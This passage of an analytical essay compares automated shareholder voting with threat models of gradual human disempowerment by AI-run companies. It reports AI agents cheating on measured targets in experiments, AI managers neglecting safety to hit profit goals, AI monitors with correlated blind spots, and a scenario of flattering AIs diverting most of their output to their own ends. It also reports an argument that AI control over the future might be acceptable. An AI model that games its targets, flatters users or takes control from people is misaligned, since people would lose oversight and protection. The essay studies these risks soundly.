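Participants' average holdings also rose, from about $110,000 to nearly $300,000, which suggests that larger accounts joined in 2026. Some savers' votes depend on their employer's choice, because employers whose retirement plans cover more than 100,000 people joined the programme in 2025.

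Many participants chose to keep delegating. Weighted by assets, 38% of selections were for a policy that follows the company's board, 28% were for the fund's own policy, and 1% were for mirror voting. The policies other than the first two, including mirror voting, covered about $51 billion, or 1.3% of eligible assets. A saver who compares the policies and decides to trust the board has made a real choice, but it is a one-time choice about whom to trust, and the saver still doesn't judge any company.

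Large investors take back their votes much more often than small ones. Institutions with about a quarter of eligible assets have enrolled in BlackRock's voting programme, compared with fewer than 5% of the individual accounts it invited, according to Hu, Bishop and Partnoy. This fits the cost explanation for delegation, since a pension fund with a billion dollars invested can spread the cost of a voting policy over far more money than a saver with $50,000.

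Pass-through voting could still change results if many more people used it. In *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*, Brav, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated that sixteen close votes in 2024 and 2025 would have gone the other way if Vanguard had voted all its index fund assets as the programme's participants chose. In 2024, two proposals that challenged management and had Vanguard's support would have failed. In 2025, splitting up Vanguard's votes would mostly have helped management's critics, because Vanguard had opposed them. The calculation assumes that people who never chose a policy would have chosen like those who did, so it shows only what a very large programme might do.

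### Standing instructions to back the board

Companies have meanwhile developed a new way to automate voting for people who own shares directly. Shareholders who enrol in a "retail voting program" give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends at every meeting. The SEC's staff cleared Exxon Mobil's programme in September 2025, and Goldman Sachs's and Tesla's a year later. Hunter (2026) explains in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* that any company can now copy Tesla's version.

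Goldman has an obvious reason to want shareholders to give standing instructions to back its board. In 2025 about a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives, and holders of about a quarter of its shares didn't vote. Out of every 100 shares, roughly 50 were voted in favour, 25 were voted against and 25 were not voted. If ten of those 25 unvoted shares had carried a standing instruction to back the board, opposition would have fallen from 33% to 29% without anyone changing their mind about the bonuses.

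Joining is voluntary, and Goldman's shareholders can still change a vote or leave the programme. Individuals vote only about 30% of their shares, compared with about 77% for institutions, which means many people who join will be giving up a vote they weren't using. But companies don't have to offer an instruction to vote against the board, or one based on a shareholder's own priorities, such as climate policy or limits on pay. The investor James McRitchie called the approved design "blatantly one-sided". Companies made little use of these programmes in the 2026 season, so their effect on voting results is still unknown.

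Owners may also have fewer questions to decide, even if savers gain more ways to direct their votes. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would end the federal rule on shareholder proposals and leave the matter to state law and each company's governing documents. The number of proposals shareholders submitted had already fallen in 2026, from 951 to 789.

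### Correction or substitution?

An optimist could say that institutions corrected themselves once people noticed what was at stake. JPMorgan moved most of its American voting in-house, many of BlackRock's large clients took back their votes, and Glass Lewis gave up a product it had sold for decades. The owners had never lost the legal right to decide. These changes are evidence against the strong claim that owners can't take back decisions they have delegated.

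A pessimist could answer that, after decades, one automatic routine was replaced by another. Funds that followed a benchmark may now follow a ready-made policy. Index funds may abstain or copy other shareholders, and individuals can instruct their brokers to side with the board in all future votes.

Large investors can generally take voting decisions back, but most savers are unlikely to. An institution with money at stake and staff who understand voting can do it within a year or two. JPMorgan had kept a voting team, which must have made leaving its advisors much easier. A small manager without one would have to hire people for work that brings in almost no fees, so it is more likely to buy another voting routine or stop voting. Most savers face fewer legal and technical obstacles than before, but forming an opinion still takes as much effort as ever relative to what their votes are worth.

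### Who pushed for the change

The pressure for these changes came mainly from companies that disliked losing votes and from Republican politicians who objected to environmental and social investing, with little coming from savers. Brav and colleagues trace part of the backlash to 2021, when Texas barred government bodies from doing business with asset managers that boycotted oil and gas companies. They suggest that the largest managers may have offered savers a choice partly to stop being a political target. If so, these managers shared their power for reasons that had little to do with what their investors wanted, even if some investors benefited.

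Critics also had practical advantages. They had only two big advisors to attack. Funds have to publish their votes, so anyone could count how often a fund agreed with ISS. The owners still held the legal right to vote, so regulators could encourage them to use it differently without taking property from anyone.

The advisors also had powerful enemies because they often opposed management. A routine that always sided with management would have given companies no reason to complain, however badly it served the owners. The SEC did fine Toews for following management without checking, but that was a small response compared with the executive order and years of lobbying that the advisors faced. A default may therefore be more likely to come under attack for annoying powerful groups than for failing the people who rely on it.

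Changes made this way may not last. The SEC tightened its rules under one administration and loosened them under the next, and its latest guidance is only days old. The 2027 voting season should show whether many index funds stop voting or start mirroring other shareholders' votes. If they keep voting as before, either their managers value the vote more than one would guess from their research budgets, or the old routine is easier to keep than to replace.

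## Where the comparison with AI-run capital breaks down

The funds and savers who tried to take back their votes owned companies that still had human managers, workers and customers. AI-run companies would differ in ways that make the voting record look too gloomy as a guide in some respects and too reassuring in others.

### How little a vote decides

Shareholders can also sell their shares, sue directors who breach their duties, and rely on a board that oversees the managers all year. Selling is often worth far more to them than voting. Suppose a fund with a $10 million stake learns from public filings that a planned takeover will destroy 10% of the company's value. Selling before other investors notice would save the fund $1 million, while voting against the takeover, with a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, would be worth an expected $10,000. A fund that researches what to buy and sell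 but automates its votes may be using its time well, so the little attention it gives to voting is weak evidence of how it would treat more valuable decisions.

Index funds can't protect themselves by selling shares, because they have to hold whatever is in the index. Selling also protects one owner at the expense of another, since every seller needs a buyer. If AI came to run most large companies in ways that served people badly, people could not all escape by selling their shares to each other.

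Even careful voters could not have changed much at some companies. Many votes are advisory, and an unopposed director may need only one vote to win. Some founders hold shares with extra votes. If a founder owns ten of a company's 100 shares, and those ten carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, and wins every ordinary ballot. The other shareholders gave up control when they bought their shares, so they lost almost no influence by automating their votes.

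This kind of founder control could become more common. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge points out that successful internet start-ups often needed little outside money, so their founders kept far more control than their investors. The largest AI developers need enormous sums and may not follow that pattern, but a small company that uses AI for most of its work could.

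### What owners would have done otherwise

Sadowsky describes shareholders before proxy advisors existed as "effectively voiceless" and traces the advisors' origins to activists such as Robert Monks, who wanted scattered owners to act together against entrenched managers. Automated voting should therefore be compared with shareholder apathy as well as with careful study of each vote.

Suppose a fund faces 100 contested items. If it studied them all, it would support management on 70 and oppose it on 30. But the fund is apathetic and would always back management, which gets 70 right by its own standards. If an advisor's default gets 80 right, automation does worse than careful study but better than what the fund would otherwise have done.

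This makes the voting record less alarming, but the same excuse won't apply to every decision owners might hand to AI. People put real effort into choosing chief executives, negotiating with suppliers and deciding which companies to fund. If they handed those decisions to AI and gave them as little attention as they give routine ballots, they would be giving up judgment they currently use.

### Holding an advisor or an AI to account

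Proxy advisors are companies run by people, so clients can sue them and legislators can question their executives. The law firm ZwillGen notes that an AI agent's developer, its operator and the firm using it can also be liable, but that this liability is different from a professional's duty to put the client first. Product liability law deals with defects and safety, so it may not cover an investment agent that is safe and works as designed but steers savers toward funds that pay its developer.

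Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) addresses such conflicts of interest. According to the trade publication Forkast, it calls for developers and the companies that deploy agents to owe users a duty of loyalty, because disclosure does little for users who can't see the conflict. Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill in June 2026 that would impose similar duties that users could not waive. Such a law could make AI agents at least as accountable as proxy advisors, provided that some company or person is responsible for each agent.

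A capable AI could also vote better than a fixed rule. An owner who follows a rule against directors with five board seats will vote against one who has just announced that they will leave two of them, while an AI system that reads the announcement can make an exception. But owners can't predict the system's votes by reading a page of rules, so they have to check what it does.

### What proxy advisors never took over

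Proxy advisors help owners vote, but AI could also take over buying, selling, bargaining and management. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes how a company could move automated operations into separate entities, with detailed instructions in their charters or contracts. The paper argues that owners could also delegate the monitoring of these entities to machines instead of relying on a human manager. The duties of loyalty and care, which govern managers' discretion, would then matter less.

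At present, an owner who votes badly may still sell in time, and if the owner doesn't sell, the board may step in. Voting, selling and board oversight work as safeguards partly because different people look at the company for different reasons. If one AI service told the owner how to vote, when to sell and whether the board was doing its job, a single misreading of the accounts could make all three fail.

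AI systems would also act faster than owners could review their decisions. A shareholder meeting has a date, published materials and usually several weeks' notice, while an AI running a company would act without waiting for a meeting. If the AI at a single company made 1,000 decisions a day, it would take just over six months to exceed the number of proposals that Vanguard's funds voted on in 2025 (190,710).

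The aims of an AI system may also be harder to know. A written voting rule has no aims, and a proxy advisor mostly wants to make money, which its clients can allow for. An AI system trained to score well on a measure can learn to do so in ways nobody intended, as many of the agents did in Vaid's experiments on cheating. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that strong rewards for what people can measure lead agents to neglect valuable things that people can't measure. An AI manager paid or trained according to quarterly profit might neglect safety or staff loyalty without intending harm.

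The biggest difference is that companies needed human workers, managers and customers as much as ever after their shareholders automated their votes, whereas AI could erode the implicit control that this need gives people. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a description of automation as "the ultimate exit from the costs and risks associated with human labour". It adds that under the dominant, shareholder-first view of corporate purpose, a board that automates to cut costs is doing what shareholders want.

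Careful voting might not prevent people as a whole from losing influence to AI. With proxy advisors, the worry is that inattentive owners let through decisions they would have opposed. But an attentive owner might gladly vote to replace a company's staff with AI, because each company that does so becomes more profitable, even if people lose influence when all companies do it. The record of inattentive voting offers no evidence about what happens when owners knowingly make that choice.

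### One harmful decision at three stages

Suppose a chemical company worth $10 billion cuts maintenance at one of its plants, saving $20 million a year but adding a 5% yearly chance of an explosion that would cost it $1 billion. The expected cost is $50 million a year, so the decision is bad for the neighbours and also for the owners, who lose a net $30 million a year on average. A fund with 0.1% of the shares bears $30,000 of that loss, and a manager who charges 0.1% of assets loses only $30 a year in fees, so the manager has almost no reason to investigate.

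Automating shareholders' votes leaves human managers running the company. Shareholders don't vote on maintenance budgets, so the most they can do about an inadequate one is oppose the directors responsible. A voting platform with rules about directors' attendance and how many boards they sit on would miss the problem. But the maintenance crew would notice, and they have reason to care because they work beside the equipment. They can refuse unsafe work, call an inspector or talk to a newspaper, so the company's safety never depended much on shareholders' votes.

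If AI casts the votes but humans still manage the company, the owners may be better protected than before. An AI voter could read inspection reports, connect a rise in small accidents with the fall in spending, and vote against the directors, while the maintenance crew and human managers stay in place. The new risk is a mistaken vote. Sadowsky imagines an AI system that confuses a board's chair with a former executive of the same name who was involved in a scandal elsewhere. The board learns of the mistake only from the voting result, if at all, and has no analyst to call. If several large funds used models that made this error, a competent chair could lose a lot of support.

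Suppose a company has an AI manager and few human workers, and AI votes its shares. The manager cuts maintenance because its target is this year's profit. Machines inspect the equipment and report to the same manager, and the AI voter relies on the reports that the manager publishes. Inspectors, insurers and neighbours can still raise the alarm, but neighbours will notice a problem such as a corroded pipe only when they see smoke, much later than a worker would have.

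| Stage | Who could notice | Who could stop it | Who would have a reason to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated votes, human managers | Workers, managers, inspectors, insurers | Workers, managers, the board, regulators | Workers and neighbours in danger, managers who fear blame, insurers |
| AI votes, human managers | The same people, plus an AI voter that reads safety data | The same people, plus funds if enough of them oppose the directors | The same people |
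| AI votes, AI managers, few workers | AI monitors, plus inspectors and insurers who check for themselves | The board, regulators, courts, owners acting together | Neighbours, insurers, regulators, owners with large stakes |

AI monitors could be as good as workers at spotting danger. If 50 workers each have an independent 5% chance of reporting a problem, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Two AI monitors that each catch 80% of such problems would together catch 96% if their errors were independent, but only 80% if they always missed the same things. Workers' reports aren't fully independent either, because fear of dismissal can silence all of them at once.

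The bigger loss at the third stage is the power to stop the plant. A crew can shut it down by refusing to run it, even if the managers and shareholders object. An AI monitor that detects the danger can only report it, unless its owner has authorized it to act.

*How to Count AIs* points out that a single human owner who found an AI-run company pursuing its own goals could still take its assets as dividends and close it down. But it adds that if the company performed well, the owner might rationally let the AIs use some of its assets for their own purposes, as a kind of salary. A fund with 0.1% of the shares would have to persuade other shareholders to close the company down, so shareholder votes could matter more once AIs run companies than they do now, when workers and managers notice most of the problems.

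Even the third stage need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. Dependence on AI or a temporary handover isn't enough. If a regulator could still order the company to bring back human engineers, and engineers were available, people would not count as permanently disempowered.

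But there may be fewer engineers each year. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people acquire expertise by doing the work, so AI that displaces junior staff also leaves fewer people able to check the work later. As fewer people can check it, companies rely more on AI to monitor AI. Funds that automated their votes faced less of this problem because they still employed analysts who studied companies to decide what to buy.

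Most of the evidence from shareholder voting comes from the first stage, and JPMorgan's use of AI research is an early step toward the second. The fear of gradual disempowerment is mainly about the third.

### Would loyal AI agents keep owners in control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed published reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson accepts that AI will do nearly all the work but denies that humanity as a whole will lose power. He argues that people will go on owning capital by default, and that very capable AI can invest it for them. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AIs do earn wages, competition from newly made copies may drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. Davidson expects wealth to become highly concentrated, since only some people own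 much capital, but those people would still hold power.

The reply assumes that the AI systems are aligned, meaning they reliably do what their owners want. Davidson thinks all humans could still lose power in that case, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit gave several answers in the discussion of Davidson's essay. It is hard to spread investments across an economy that is changing so fast. Property rights and taxes also depend on the state, so people without wages would need the state to keep acting in their interest. An institution's AI might be loyal to the institution rather than to the people nominally in charge. Officials can also collect income in someone's name without giving that person any say over it. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's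 Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a great deal of say in what was collected and could spend the money, but now they have practically no say.

Another commenter objected that kings gave up power under pressure. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to the others. The objection seems right, and it makes the monarchy a poor example of losing control without noticing. Automated voting is a better example because nobody forced funds to stop reading ballots, and many kept the legal right to decide how to vote but seldom used it.

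The voting record therefore bears on only part of Davidson's argument. A voting platform is about as obedient as an agent can be, yet funds still leave many contested ballots to it. Even an obedient agent doesn't keep its owner in control if the owner never reviews its instructions or results.

Davidson could answer that owners don't need to make the decisions as long as the decisions are good for them. In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a sceptic says there is no massive gap between what shareholders want and what companies do, and that people are happy to buy shares. Shareholders have kept receiving profits through decades of automated voting, which is real evidence for this view. But human managers, courts and competitors helped keep companies acting in shareholders' interests throughout, so we can't tell from the record how well owners would do if those checks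 were weaker.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi questions the assumption that people will keep most of the capital, or control over the future, once AI and robots can fully replace human labour. Voting data can't show whether they will, because proxy advisors never owned the shares they voted on.

Access to investments is another weak point. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, a commenter replying on Kulveit's behalf said that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* calls the wider trend the "privatization of returns", because the very rich can buy into private companies that ordinary retirement savers can't. Another commenter replied that such restrictions apply to AIs at least as much as to people. If so, the restrictions concentrate wealth among rich investors, as Davidson expects, without transferring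 it to AIs.

For an ordinary saver, there may be little difference between power becoming more concentrated and everyone losing it. So far, large institutions have used pass-through voting to take back their votes far more often than individuals have. That supports the first outcome, which Davidson predicts, more than the second.

### Would people listen to warnings?

Another reply is that a loyal AI would warn its owner before things went wrong, and that someone about to lose control of a company could ask an AI what to do. One commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues doubts this, citing a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI that serves someone's preferences adds no wisdom of its own, so if the owner prefers not to think about a problem, a faithful AI may leave it alone. An AI that pushed its owner to be wiser would avoid this, but it would also be steering the person it is supposed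 to obey.

Another commenter replies that people who ignore good advice lose influence only once. If 1% of people listened, they would keep their share of influence over the future, and human control would fall about a hundredfold but not disappear. That may save humanity as a whole from total disempowerment, but the other 99% would still lose their influence. The low take-up of voting programmes suggests that few people might listen, although savers have much more reason to act on a warning that their savings are in danger than to choose a voting policy.

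Davidson also makes the strongest case for the opposing side. In this scenario, many companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer systems that flatter them to systems that tell them unwelcome truths. To keep up with rivals, people have to use AI that gives them a little value and uses more than 99% of what it produces for its own ends. People who see this happening warn the rest, who take the warnings as attacks. Davidson finds the scenario coherent but doubts that change on this scale is likely.

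If Matsusaka and Shu are right that many funds put up with unsuitable advice to get the voting platform, the market for voting advice offers some evidence that customers will sometimes pay for a convenient product that serves them imperfectly. But funds had little at stake in most of those votes, and people might be much more careful about an AI that managed all their money.

People need to be able to correct an AI, but they also need help noticing what needs correcting, such as the alerts on a voting platform. Funds can already correct these platforms easily, and they lose influence over their votes mainly because they don't check them. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that gradual disempowerment is exactly the problem that "corrigibility", the property of an AI that people can reliably correct or shut down, would solve. To solve it, corrigibility would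 have to include helping people notice problems.

### Competition and resistance

Davidson also argues that a gradual threat, unlike a sudden takeover, leaves people time to respond, and that they could use AI to help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises gradual scenarios for including the feedback that makes things worse but leaving out the feedback that would slow them down, as if people would watch their own decline without fighting back. Jedlička points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the Luddites did. Europe, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so a loss of control in one place need not spread everywhere.

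Resistance might still fail. Jedlička notes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and expects workers and companies that depend on AI to form a rival bloc to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states with AI-run security forces could put down a revolt.

The campaign against proxy advisors fits Jedlička's view in that the advisors' growing influence did provoke organised opposition. But much of what the opponents won either helped boards or gave fund managers reasons to vote less, so opposition can take power from whoever writes the voting policy without returning it to the owners.

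Competition is the usual reason to doubt that people would act in time, even with good warnings. Two companies might each be run by people with AI help, but one tells its AI to make the company as strong as possible, while the other adds that people must stay in charge, which slows it down. If stronger companies take over weaker ones each year, human control disappears even though all the AIs did what they were told. Davidson answers that an owner can let an AI make money with no oversight and still keep the profits, so competition gives no one a reason to let AIs own capital.

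Fund managers have faced a mild version of this pressure, since research on ballots costs money and investors like low fees. Many cut the research and kept both the shares and the returns, as we would expect from Davidson's answer. They also lost touch with how their votes were decided, which fits the example of the two companies. We can't tell from the record whether owners would still receive a company's profits if they had lost touch just as much with every other part of it.

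*The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* doubts that huge numbers of people would die if human labour lost its value, and proposes more narrowly targeted measures than usual. Evidence about shareholder votes has little bearing on how many people would go hungry, which depends mostly on taxes, welfare and who owns capital.

The comparison also cannot settle whether losing control would be bad. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a great improvement, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A reply to Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that a peaceful loss of human influence is much less troubling if AI agents deserve control over the future as human children do. Someone who accepts that view could agree with every claim about nominal control and still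 see no reason to prevent the loss of real control.
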